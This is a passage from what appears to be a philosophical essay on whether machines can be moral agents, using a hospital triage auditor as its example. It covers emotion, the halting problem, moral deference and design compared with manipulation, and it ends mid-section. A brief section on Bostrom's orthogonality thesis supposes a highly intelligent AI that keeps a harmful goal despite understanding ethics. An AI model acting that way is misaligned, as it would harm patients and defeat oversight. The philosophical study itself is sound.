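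Véliz therefore also needs her argument about feeling. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle gives the robot no reason to help, because it has no desires and does not know how sore arms feel. Likewise, if someone tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and it moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. People who consider hurting someone remember what pain is like and flinch. A machine could have only a list of items with numbers for their importance, because "entities that do not feel cannot value".

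If she is right, the argument for the inquiry requirement counts against machines, because step 2 concerns sensitivity to values as values. The auditor might correctly report that the staff give some patients' pain half weight, but nothing could matter to it, so it could not really ask whether the pain matters more than the staff think.

Others also tie moral judgment to emotion. *The heart of an AI* starts from the assumption that AI cannot at present make appropriate moral judgments because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy. In an argument Semler discusses, Raffaele Rodogno claims that only someone who has mastered when certain emotions are appropriate can use the concept of wrongness correctly. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who has a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour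 that sighted people draw, but in his view she could not grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on how they look. A being without moral emotions would likewise miss part of the meaning of "wrong".

### Semler on pain, red and decisions without feeling

Semler accepts that nobody can fully possess the concept of pain without having felt pain, but denies that a moral agent needs the full concept. People also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about other people's pain. A being with only that concept could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

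Semler replies that Rodogno sets too high a standard for having the concept of red. It is implausible that the blind person lacks the concept altogether because she cannot make a few inferences. She can also learn by other means that blue calms people and which brain processes explain this. She might even guess that red suggests anger, since it is the colour of blood and fire. If the comparison with "wrong" holds, a being without moral emotions could learn most of what it would have learned from having them.

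Semler disputes the claim that an agent must feel the pull of reasons, pointing out that people make many decisions without feeling it. They sometimes follow an argument that does not move them, or they feel pulled equally in two directions and have to reason their way to an answer. If we found out that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

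Véliz's best answer is that this woman, like everyone in Semler's other examples, has felt something at some time. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt the same pain they are thinking about. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, she says, because he knows in general what pain is like. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and that it is partly speculative to claim that one could. But Semler doubts that a little experience gives people the understanding Véliz thinks it does. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and a depressed person could fairly object to a friend who claimed it was. People can also see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

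The hospital case supports Semler on one point. The staff had all felt pain themselves but still discounted some patients' pain. If anything, their feelings were at fault, since those patients' pain moved them less. Anyone who compared the waiting times in the records could see that they were unequal. The auditor needed no sympathy to notice this, or to see that the staff themselves did not accept any difference between the groups as a justification.

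Véliz's argument is stronger on the question of why pain matters at all. In its memo, the auditor assumes that pain matters and objects that the staff count it unequally. If a sceptic asked why pain should count, a person could refer to what it is like, but the auditor could cite only what people say and do about it. The auditor could still raise the sceptic's question, examine the answers and notice when they conflict, which seems to be inquiry. But it would depend on people for an important piece of evidence, namely what pain is like.

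Véliz also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. That is a reason to be careful about whom we hold accountable when an algorithm does harm, but it is not evidence of what a machine could find out about ethics.

### Passamonti and the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases his argument on a theorem that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The theorem is that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt (eventually stop) or run for ever. The prediction is easy for some programs, such as "Add 2 and 2, then stop", which halts, and "Count upwards from 1 until you reach a number below 1", which runs for ever.

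1. Suppose there is a program, Predictor, that takes the text of any program together with any input and always reports correctly whether the program will halt on that input.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary runs Predictor to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If Predictor's output is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
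3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Predictor's output is "halts", Contrary runs for ever. If the output is "runs for ever", Contrary halts. Predictor is wrong either way.
4. So Predictor cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works in every case, but correct answers are still possible in particular cases. For example, a beginner can see that "add 2 and 2, then stop" will halt. Passamonti states the result more loosely, as if for a given machine and input no other machine could predict whether the first will find a solution.

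Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned from data to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields, and it must decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it will follow its last instruction and strike without having decided to. He argues from the halting problem that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, and concludes that machines which learn their moral principles from data are not moral agents.

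But the engineers only need to know that their one drone will always do something, which doesn't require a checker that works on every possible program. They can build the drone to guarantee this. For example, they could have it abort whenever it has not reached an answer within two seconds, although it would then sometimes act without having answered the moral question. By choosing to make it abort rather than strike, the engineers would have answered part of that question themselves.

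Passamonti thinks machines that learn from data are especially unpredictable because nobody can interpret what they have learned. However, engineers can know that a network will finish its calculation even if they understand very little about its weights. A typical trained network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so the calculation takes a known number of steps. A language model such as the auditor produces its text a piece at a time, and engineers can limit the number of pieces. Programs that follow explicit rules and search for a proof are at greater risk of running indefinitely, but Passamonti leaves their case for others to investigate.

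Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps without any new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so in principle it is always possible to find out whether it halts. This method is useless in practice because 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so people rely on time limits instead.

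Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's position would always decide, even if only to carry on. But people sometimes freeze, faint or argue until it is too late, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a given officer will not. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the same theorem would limit predictions about brains. Even if it could not, that would not guarantee that people always decide. If moral agents had to be certain to decide every time, there would therefore be no moral agents. Passamonti accepts that many of the drone's decisions may be computable.

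His argument is even weaker against inquiry than against decision. Some people wonder all their lives whether it is wrong to eat animals and die undecided, but they have still inquired. If the auditor worked on such a question until somebody switched it off, its failure to reach an answer would not show that it hadn't been inquiring.

### Whether the agent would act on its answer

Suppose the auditor does inquire and correctly concludes that the discount is unfair. It saves its memo to a file that nobody reads, and the other machine ranks the patients as before. An agent that finds the moral truth may do nothing about it, and philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is deficient in its motives or in its judgment.

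According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief alone never moves anyone to act. A nurse goes to the cupboard because she believes the morphine is there and wants to relieve a patient's pain. Someone who had the same belief but didn't care about the patient would stay where he was. If the theory is correct, a moral discovery will change what an agent does only if the agent has a relevant desire, such as the desire to do what is right.

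Véliz describes her own view as Humean and concludes that beings without feelings lack moral motivation, but the Humean theory of motivation does not imply this. Semler explains that the popular modern version identifies desires by how they combine with beliefs to produce action, not by how they feel. A teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Semler argues that a being without consciousness could, in the same sense, want other people to be well off. It might have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Kantians reject the Humean theory and hold that reason alone can move an agent to do its duty, so feeling is unnecessary on their view too.

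Philosophers often discuss moral motivation using the example of the amoralist, a person who agrees that what he is doing is wrong but is not at all moved to stop. Motivational internalists think no such person could exist. They say that anyone who judges something wrong is already somewhat inclined against it, so the amoralist must be using "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. Externalists think he can sincerely judge his action wrong and still be unmoved. They can point out that people in deep depression sometimes know perfectly well what they ought to do and feel no inclination to do it.

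For an externalist, the auditor that wrote the unread memo may have discovered that the discount is wrong and still be as indifferent as the amoralist. For an internalist, an auditor with no tendency to act on its conclusion has not judged the discount wrong, and its memo only reports what people would call wrong. Sparks's account of moral judgment fits the internalist reading, because he requires the answer to a moral question to affect what the agent does.

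### Psychopaths

Psychopaths seem to resemble the amoralist. Véliz describes them as having normal or high intelligence but no real remorse, guilt or sympathy. They can report what others consider wrong without any moral conviction of their own. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, Véliz thinks they are not full moral agents, because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. She uses their example to show that making an algorithm more intelligent would not automatically make it a moral agent.

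Psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so on Véliz's own account their problem is not a complete lack of sentience. She answers that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, since moral emotions may also be needed. She also cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that being less sensitive to one's own pain may make one less sensitive to other people's. This correlation cannot show that someone who felt no pain would be unable to think about ethics.

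Jeanette Kennett and Elisa Aaltola disagree about what psychopaths lack. As Semler reports, Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but still deliberate about moral questions and make moral judgments, so moral agency does not require empathy. Aaltola replies by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share that feeling. She thinks that autistic people have little cognitive empathy and a lot of affective empathy, while the reverse is true of psychopaths. On her view, then, moral agency requires affective empathy, which a machine without feelings could not have.

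These are generalisations about groups whose members differ greatly. Even if they are accurate, they do not establish Aaltola's conclusion. Psychopaths would show that being good at representing other people's feelings is not enough to make someone a moral agent, and autistic people would show that it is not necessary. To show that affective empathy is necessary, one would need people who lack it, are otherwise unimpaired and fail to be moral agents. Psychopaths do not fit this description, because many also have trouble governing their own behaviour rationally, which might explain their failure instead.

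Semler adds that psychopaths may be moral agents, but bad ones. They may understand what wrongness is and choose to ignore it, or lack the motivation to avoid it. Whether they understand it is partly a question for psychologists, who have not settled it. If psychopaths do understand it, they can find out what is right but do not care, and most of us would still want to hold them responsible. If they do not, their detachment has also deprived them of that understanding, which gives some support to Véliz's view that moral knowledge depends on feeling.

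### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends the worry to machines. He holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Véliz cites the thesis to argue that the most intelligent robot people could build might not care at all about the welfare of sentient beings.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have criticised the use of the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI endangers humanity. That argument also assumes that machines will greatly exceed people in general intelligence. According to Müller and Cannon, the thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a given goal. Human general intelligence also includes the ability to think about goals and whether they are worth pursuing. If a machine had that ability, it would no longer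 be obvious that it could keep just any goal. They conclude that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Olle Häggström and Leonard Dung have published replies defending the view that highly intelligent machines could have bad goals. The distinction between two kinds of intelligence leaves that possibility open. A machine whose only goal was to maximise the number of patients discharged could read every work of moral philosophy, understand the case for caring about pain and still keep its goal, just as a learner with a fixed reward would normally choose to keep that reward. Being able to question a goal does not ensure that one will give it up, even if the goal is bad.

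However, the orthogonality thesis does not support the view that machines can never be moral. If almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, then so can the goal of doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An auditor with this goal and some control over the rankings would correct them as soon as it concluded that the discount was unfair. This would fit the Humean theory, since the auditor would have the desire required for its new belief to motivate action.

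It would be too strict to say that this auditor does not act for moral reasons, though one might find its motive somewhat lacking. It corrects the ranking because correcting it is right, and it would have left these patients waiting just as readily if it had concluded that their pain did not matter. A good nurse, by contrast, hurries to a patient because he is in pain, and Arpaly's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim because Jim is a fellow human being. But some of the best people have done their duty from conscience when they felt no sympathy, and a wish to do what is right may lead in time to a direct concern for the things that make actions right.

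### Whether inquiry could be enough

An auditor that reaches the right conclusion but cannot act on it is not a moral agent. It differs from a doctor who recognises that the discount is wrong but does nothing because she wants to avoid a quarrel. We blame her because she could have acted on her conclusion. The ability to inquire is therefore not sufficient for moral agency, even if it is necessary. An agent must also be able to let the answer guide its actions, whether through a desire of the kind Hume thought necessary or, as Kantians believe, through reason itself.

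An agent that can inquire into ethics probably has much of what else a moral agent needs. To ask whether the discount was fair, the auditor had to be able to recognise pain as morally relevant, count it as a reason and follow an explanation of why like cases deserve like treatment. An agent that could do all this, and could change the rankings in light of its answer, would act for moral reasons, which is the first half of the definition of a moral agent.

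The other half is responsibility. Sparrow's point about remorse and Véliz's about punishment are stronger objections here than they are against inquiry. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be only for show, because it does not value its freedom. She is right about punishment that is meant to hurt. But when patients blame a doctor, they usually also want her to admit that she treated them unfairly, explain why, put it right and not do it again. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it was wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to excuse it. Someone who thinks that an apology is worthless unless the wrongdoer feels sorry will excuse both the zombie and an auditor that inquires well and acts on what it finds.

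## Whether a machine can be a moral agent with judgments taken from people

A machine that could recognise its wrongs and make amends for them might still have got all its moral views from people. The hospital's ranking machine learned from the staff's decisions, and the auditor learned from text that people wrote. Some philosophers think that taking its judgments from people is enough to disqualify a machine from being a moral agent.

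### The Moral Decision Machine

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) imagines the Moral Decision Machine, which takes all its moral judgments from people. In the distant future, computer scientists build a database of moral decisions from hundreds of years of human history, with an entry for almost any circumstance. Each entry, which he calls a snapshot, records the physical facts of the situation, the relationships involved and the role of the person who decided. The machine works in three steps.

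1. It gathers the same kinds of facts about its present situation, using sensors, internet searches and its own memory.
2. It searches the database for a situation that matches in every relevant respect.
3. It does exactly what the person in that snapshot did.

Suppose a man is holding one hostage in a building with three entrances at two in the morning, and reporters are taking an interest. The machine finds a human negotiator who faced nearly the same situation and repeats what she said and did, including how she explained herself to her colleagues. If the situation changes significantly, the machine searches again.

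Gudmunsen offers the machine as a counterexample to the view that machines cannot respond adequately to moral reasons, whether because morality cannot be codified or because machines lack emotions, consciousness or an evolutionary history. His argument relies on supervenience, the widely accepted idea that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some ordinary fact. The negotiator responded to reasons that arose from the facts in front of her. The machine matches those facts and repeats her response, so Gudmunsen concludes that it responds to the same reasons.

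One objection is that repeating someone's act is different from acting for her reasons. The negotiator spoke gently to keep the hostage alive, while the machine speaks gently because the negotiator did. Gudmunsen grants that the machine "might not be able to express, identify or understand those reasons", but he thinks it still responds to them. He also rejects the objection that the judgment is not the machine's own, because a person who uses a calculator still acts for herself. He adds that the database is part of the machine. The machine could not respond to moral reasons if the database were removed, but people could not do so after a lobotomy, and nobody takes that to show that they don't respond to moral reasons now.

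Gudmunsen accepts that the machine might behave oddly. If the hostage-taker does not surrender when the one in the snapshot did, the next match might be a negotiator who prefers to storm the building, and the machine would switch from caution to aggression. It would also repeat people's blunders. He answers that most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons, and that people who sometimes blunder are still moral agents.

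Other objections concern whether anyone could build the machine, since no two situations are exactly alike and old decisions may not suit new circumstances. Gudmunsen replies that situations have to match exactly only in what matters morally. For example, a driver looking at a phone may be the same in those respects as any other distracted driver.

### Deciding which facts are relevant

Somebody has to decide what matters morally before the machine can search for a match. Suppose the hospital builds a Moral Decision Machine from 1,000 past decisions about patients whose pain was 8 out of 10. In 100 of them, the patient belonged to the neglected group and the staff gave the pain half its proper weight.

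If the designers treat group membership as relevant, a new patient from the group will match only those 100 snapshots, and the machine will always discount her pain. If they treat it as irrelevant and the machine picks at random from all 1,000, the chance that it discounts her pain falls to 10 per cent, and every other patient now runs the same risk. In choosing between these, the designers answer a moral question that the machine cannot raise.

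Gudmunsen suggests adjusting the matching until most people agree that it captures all the morally relevant differences. This would catch mistakes that most people can recognise, but the hospital staff had not noticed their discount and might have approved a system that preserved it. This doesn't refute Gudmunsen, who claims only that the machine responds to moral reasons adequately, as ordinary people do. But it shows that the machine's responsiveness depends on other people's moral judgment both for the decisions in the database and for how the machine searches it.

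### Believing something because a friend said so

Gudmunsen nevertheless denies that the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent. A moral agent must also be responsible for what it does, and he argues that the machine cannot be responsible because it depends on moral deference. He draws on a debate about when people should take moral judgments from each other.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Eleanor asks a normally reliable friend rather than thinking about the issues further. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

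Many people feel that something is wrong here, although it is hard to say what. Nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer, or if she listened to her friend's arguments and assessed them. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) locates the problem in what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim made without supporting reasons.

One suggestion is that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on. If so, Eleanor should give up moral judgments altogether, but people think she should make up her own mind. Another suggestion is that reliable moral advisers are hard to find, but Hills replies that worries about disagreement and unreliability apply just as much to Eleanor's own judgment.

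Hills's own explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not grasp why, so she is poorly placed to judge similar cases. Hills also thinks acting on such a belief earns less credit. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She points out that a patient has good reason to take the medicine her doctor recommends, and thinks acting on sound moral advice can deserve credit in the same way. Hills answers that the credit belongs to the adviser, who has the expertise.

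Two other explanations concern character. Robert Howell argues that someone who learns from a friend that she should give to the needy may lack the feelings and habits that usually go with that belief. Andreas Mogensen thinks that the moral beliefs we live by should express who we are, and that beliefs taken from others do not do this.

Hills still accepts that children may defer to their parents, and that adults may defer to others when they have good reason to distrust their own judgment. In an example from Karen Jones, Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he cannot see why.

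### Sliwa's defence of moral advice

Sreenivasen (2023) observes that even philosophers who defend moral deference often try to explain what is objectionable about it. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference is no more objectionable than relying on other people about anything else.

In one of her everyday examples, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more, and they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. In another, a girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her, so she asks someone outside the group. The couple may know that the parents would be happy to pay and still rely on their friend to tell them whether it is fair to ask.

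Sliwa gives two reasons why taking advice can be sensible. The adviser may be less biased than the couple, who would save money if the answer were yes. Or the adviser may be better at drawing certain distinctions. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness to learning to read X-rays, where a trainee has to see many examples and benefits from a supervisor's verdict on the difficult ones. Taking advice can therefore improve the trainee's own judgment.

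She thinks the disturbing cases have some other fault. Sam, for example, sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save her. This troubles us because he didn't already know the answer. Given that he didn't, asking was the best thing he could do.

The hospital example supports Sliwa's view. If a nurse suspected that she was biased against the neglected patients, and one of them told her that the ranking was unfair, she would do well to believe it. If she insisted on making up her own mind, she would probably go on discounting their pain. After believing the patient, she could still ask why the ranking was unfair, so inquiry can start with deference.

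But the people in Sliwa's examples already understand a good deal about morality. They know what fairness is and care about it. Gudmunsen cites Sliwa for the view that it is practically impossible to identify a moral authority, but Sliwa's examples suggest that people often know which of their friends is the better judge. They can defer on one question because they don't defer on all of them, whereas the Moral Decision Machine has no judgment of its own.

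### Hills's six abilities

Hills describes moral understanding as a set of six abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason it is true. A person who understands why *p* is true judges that *p*, judges that *q* is the reason, and can do four things with *p* and *q* in the right circumstances. She can also do two of these things with a similar claim, *p*′, and its reason, *q*′.

Suppose a woman whose pain is 8 and a man whose pain is 4 both need a bed, and neither belongs to the neglected group. Let *p* be the claim that she should get a bed before him. Let *q* be the fact that she is in more pain and their cases are otherwise alike.

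| Ability | Whether the hospital's ranking machine has it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | No. Its inputs are patients' records, and it cannot process an explanation. |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | No. It produces only a list. |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | In part. It puts the woman first, but nothing in it represents the thought that she *should* be first. |
| Conclude *p*′ from *q*′ | Not dependably. It goes wrong when the patients belong to different groups. |
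| Give *q* as the explanation when told *p* | No. |
| Give *q*′ as the explanation when told *p*′ | No. |

The fourth ability shows most clearly what the machine lacks. Suppose the woman had belonged to the neglected group and the man's pain had been 5. The machine would have given her 4 points and him 5, so he would have got the bed, even though the reason for putting her first had not changed. Someone who understood why pain mattered in the first case would have seen that it mattered in the second.

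The Moral Decision Machine is harder to assess. Gudmunsen says that it may not understand its reasons, but later says that it has moral understanding because it responds to reasons adequately. If a colleague asked the machine why it had spoken gently to the hostage-taker, it would find a snapshot of somebody answering that question and repeat the answer. With a large enough database, its behaviour might display all six abilities.

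However, the person who made the decision and the person who explained it could be different people with different reasons. The first may have wanted to save the hostage and the second to protect his career. The machine would combine the first person's action with the second person's words without judging that either reason supported what it did, so Gudmunsen's earlier remark seems more accurate. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills, who describes a virtuous person as her own moral compass, in contrast to someone merely "having access to a moral compass". The machine seems closer to the latter, because its database gives it access to many people's moral judgments.

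The auditor does better because, in its memo, it explains what is wrong with the discount, applies the same principle to both groups and responds to criticism. If it could do this consistently in new cases, it would meet Hills's conditions as far as anyone could tell from its behaviour. But *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list is too narrow because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who has lain awake in pain may understand something about these patients that the auditor does not.

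None of the six abilities is the ability to question one's values. Someone could explain all her moral judgments and extend them to new cases without ever wondering whether her reasons were good. If moral deference is bad because it leaves people without understanding, that is a reason to require moral agents to have understanding, but a further argument is needed to show that they must also be able to inquire into moral truth.

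### Why Gudmunsen denies that the machine is responsible

The people in the snapshots never spoke to the Moral Decision Machine or meant to advise it. Gudmunsen thinks it still defers to them, since a person can defer to a gesture and doesn't need anyone's consent to defer. The machine treats what someone did as settling what is right, regardless of other evidence.

He then argues that two objections to this deference don't apply to the machine. The first is that deference makes people less responsive to moral reasons, but he has already argued that the machine responds to them adequately. The second is that moral experts are hard to find, but the machine is "morally blind", so relying on people is as sensible for it as relying on directions is for a blind person.

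But suppose that deference is bad because it undermines autonomy, which is close to Mogensen's explanation. Then the machine is not autonomous, because its actions do not come from values or capacities of its own. Philosophers generally agree that responsibility requires autonomy, so the machine would not be responsible. Gudmunsen makes this conclusion conditional on deference undermining autonomy.

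However, people who defer usually remain responsible. If a new nurse discounted these patients' pain only because a senior doctor told her this was right, we would blame her as well as the doctor. She could have looked at the patients and asked why their pain counted for less, and much of our blame would be for her failure to do so.

The Moral Decision Machine could not have assessed the judgments it took from people, which is a better reason for excusing it than the mere fact that it defers. The argument should therefore be about agents that cannot assess the judgments they take from others and so can *only* defer.

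### Whether a trained language model defers

Gudmunsen thinks that many existing systems defer, including those that people control directly and those that learn from a supervisor's feedback. He calls systems that rely on human-generated data, such as language models, a borderline case.

He also compares language models to the Moral Decision Machine, misleadingly describing them as searching large databases for matches. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text well, and further training usually favours the responses that people prefer. The model doesn't normally look anything up in its training text when it answers. It would answer as before if engineers deleted that text, whereas the Moral Decision Machine could do nothing without its database.

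This difference does not show that a language model judges for itself. The ranking machine does not look up the staff's old decisions either, and it still reproduces their discount. Similarly, a person may forget who told her that eating meat was wrong and go on believing it for years without knowing why.

Asking what would change the judgment is more informative. Hills describes the strongest kind of trust as believing something because the speaker said it, whatever other reasons one has. If the auditor dropped its objection as soon as a senior doctor told it to, it would be deferring to him. If it kept the objection when he merely insisted, but withdrew it when he gave a good counterargument, it would not be deferring, even though it learned from people what a good argument looks like.

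A child is a useful comparison for the auditor. A small boy believes that hitting is wrong because his mother says so. He also sees his sister cry when he hits her, and learns what being hit is like when she hits him back. These experiences help him understand the rule and may later help him correct it. Similarly, Sliwa's trainee sees the X-ray as well as hearing the supervisor's verdict.

A language model's training text contains people's moral verdicts, along with their reasons, objections and descriptions of what it is like to be hit. But if people left out or played down one group's suffering, the model would have little other evidence of it. People also disagree about morality, so the model cannot agree with all of them, and its training has to produce some way of dealing with the conflict. This could be an understanding of which reasons are better, or only a tendency to say what raters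 like to hear.

A trained model could therefore resemble the database machine in some respects and a child in others. To decide which resemblance matters more, we need to know what the model can now do with what it learned, since the fact that it learned from people doesn't settle the question.

### The parity argument

Defenders of moral agency in machines often answer the worry that machines get their values from people by pointing out that people get theirs from others too. Nobody chooses her genes, her parents or the first moral rules she learns, but we still hold adults responsible for what they do. If getting one's values from others prevented responsibility, no human would be responsible. Behdadi and Munthe report this as an objection to any rule that excludes machines because somebody designed them.

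One reply is that people can later revise what they learned. The nurse may have picked up the discount from her colleagues, but she can notice it and try to overcome it, which the ranking machine cannot do. This difference is real, but it concerns what they can do now, not where their values came from. The objection would not apply to a machine that could revise its values.

The auditor might be such a machine, depending on how the engineers set it up. If its weights are fixed and it keeps no record of past conversations, it will start each new one with the views its training gave it. If it can save its conclusions and consult them later, its changes of mind can last.

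Another reply is that designers control a machine much more closely than parents control a child. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that programming a robot's character is like manipulating a person, and that the robot, like a manipulated person, is therefore not responsible.

### Whether design is like manipulation

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and enjoys it, while Beth works less because she enjoys many other things. Their dean cannot persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists alter her mind to give her values just like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of her new life. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike, so autonomy must depend partly on an agent's history.

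But the scientists overrode values Beth already had, and a newly built machine has none to override. Another of Mele's cases is closer to designing a machine. Diana, who can predict the future, assembles a human zygote so that it will grow into Ernie, a man of excellent self-control who will decide thirty years later, after careful thought, to do what she wants. Frankfurt and Watson hold that agents like Ernie can be responsible, because responsibility depends on how an agent's mind works, not on who or what arranged it. John Martin Fischer excuses people whose values someone has overridden, but he too thinks Ernie is responsible.

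Gudmunsen disagrees and tries to find a difference between Ernie and ordinary people. He starts from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's account of an action's causal source, roughly the cause on which the action most reliably depends. If you go home because you decide to, your decision is normally the causal source, even if a friend's request influenced you, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay.

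Gudmunsen then proposes a condition he calls Agentless Sources. Under this condition, an agent does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. Parents and friends may be the source of some of our habits and tastes, but most of what we do has its source in our own decisions or in evolved dispositions such as hunger. A person indoctrinated from birth by her parents or a cult would probably fail the condition. So would nearly all machines, because they have no evolved dispositions to weaken their designers' influence.

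One difficulty for this proposal is that natural forces could have given Beth Ann's values, for instance if she had walked through an electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then be autonomous. Yet she would have the same thoughts and the same ability to reconsider her life as the Beth whom the scientists altered, so it's hard to see why only one of them should be responsible for what she does. We may be inclined to excuse the Beth whom the scientists altered because we can blame them instead, but we can blame them without excusing her. Deery and Nahmias themselves allow that responsibility can sometimes be shared.

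Upbringing is another problem for the idea that reliable influence threatens autonomy. Some parents are very good at raising kind children, and some cults are bad at indoctrination, so the idea implies that the kind child's autonomy is under greater threat than that of a child raised in such a cult. Gudmunsen could answer that the kind child learned to think for herself, so her own thinking is the most reliable cause of what she does. That seems right, but it means that her autonomy comes from her ability to assess what her parents taught her, and a designed machine might have the same ability.

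The auditor's engineers did not know about the discount and did not expect a memo about it. The memo depended much more on the patients' records and the auditor's reasoning about them than on anything the engineers wanted it to say. Engineers with other aims would have built a different auditor, but the same is true of parents raising a child.

The comparison with manipulation is much more convincing when designers restrict what a machine's reflection can lead to. Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial people whose makers give them an overwhelming desire to serve human beings. They might be able to reflect on this desire, but they would find it almost impossible to choose another life. Their makers have decided in advance how they will live, as a cult tries to do with its children.

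### Evolving moral agents

Gudmunsen thinks evolution is the most promising way to produce machines that are both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. He draws on research in artificial life, in which programs reproduce, mutate and compete inside a simulated world. In a platform called Avida, each organism's genome is a list of instructions. Jeff Clune and colleagues enabled Avida organisms to evolve a tendency to help others with similar genomes at some disadvantage to themselves. These organisms did better than both the original kind and organisms that helped everyone.

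According to Gudmunsen, organisms like these are still not autonomous, because researchers choose their world and their possible mutations to answer a particular question. He proposes a far richer simulation, with changing climates, many ways to survive, and a simplified physics detailed enough for organisms to evolve from something like cells. The designers would automate the world's creation and then leave it alone.

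Gudmunsen thinks they should not even pick the most promising world. If they generated 10,000 worlds and selected one because its organisms seemed likely to develop brains, they might undermine those organisms' autonomy, so he recommends choosing at random. But if only 10 of the 10,000 worlds would ever produce brains, a random choice would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one of them.

Because cooperation helps organisms survive in many environments, Gudmunsen expects it to evolve in these simulated worlds too. He thinks there is a high chance that some organisms will evolve to respond to moral reasons about as well as chimpanzees do, and a lower but significant chance that some will become full moral agents. He admits that their morality would be difficult to apply outside the simulation.

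Clune's result is a reason for caution, because the successful organisms helped their own kind and neglected the rest, much as the hospital staff did. Evolution might free a machine from its designers' prejudices but give it prejudices of its own. Gudmunsen hopes that a non-human point of view would help people notice biases that all human beings share, since asking more human beings would not help. That could happen, but only if somebody compared the two points of view and asked which was right.

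### Inquiry, understanding or independence

The deference argument gives little support to the idea that a moral agent's values must come from a source that no other agent controls. The case of the two Beths suggests that such a source is unnecessary. It would also be insufficient, since an evolved organism might only copy its neighbours and so depend on others as much as the Moral Decision Machine does.

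The argument gives much better support to a requirement of understanding. The Moral Decision Machine can only repeat what people did, and it has no grasp of the reasons that would let it reject a bad example. Eleanor and Peter do not understand why the claims they accept are true, but they understand enough about other moral matters to recognize monstrous advice from a friend. A moral agent needs enough independence to judge at least some questions by its own grasp of the reasons, even when other people tell it something different.

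An agent could have that much independence without being able to inquire into its values. A midwife in an isolated village, for example, might have learned everything she knows about right and wrong from her mother. She could explain her judgments, apply them to unfamiliar cases and turn down bad advice from a stranger, but not wonder whether the village's values are right. She would not be deferring to anyone in making these judgments, so the deference argument gives no reason to deny that she would be a moral agent.

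Now suppose the village has always given less weight to some women's pain, and she does too. She doesn't understand why their pain should count fully, because she doesn't believe it should. If giving it less weight doesn't conflict with anything else she values, she could discover the mistake only by questioning what she learned, which she can't do. It would be unfair to blame her for this mistake, but we could still hold her responsible for neglecting a patient whose pain she knew she ought to relieve.

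## Whether ethical inquiry needs a moral truth to find

Calling the midwife mistaken about some women's pain assumes there is a truth about it that she missed. The inquiry requirement makes the same assumption, since the inquiry must aim at moral truth. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels, can accept this assumption literally, but they have to explain how a mind could be reliably connected to such truths. Constructivists and expressivists instead have to explain what an inquirer is trying to get right.

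### What tracking a moral truth would involve

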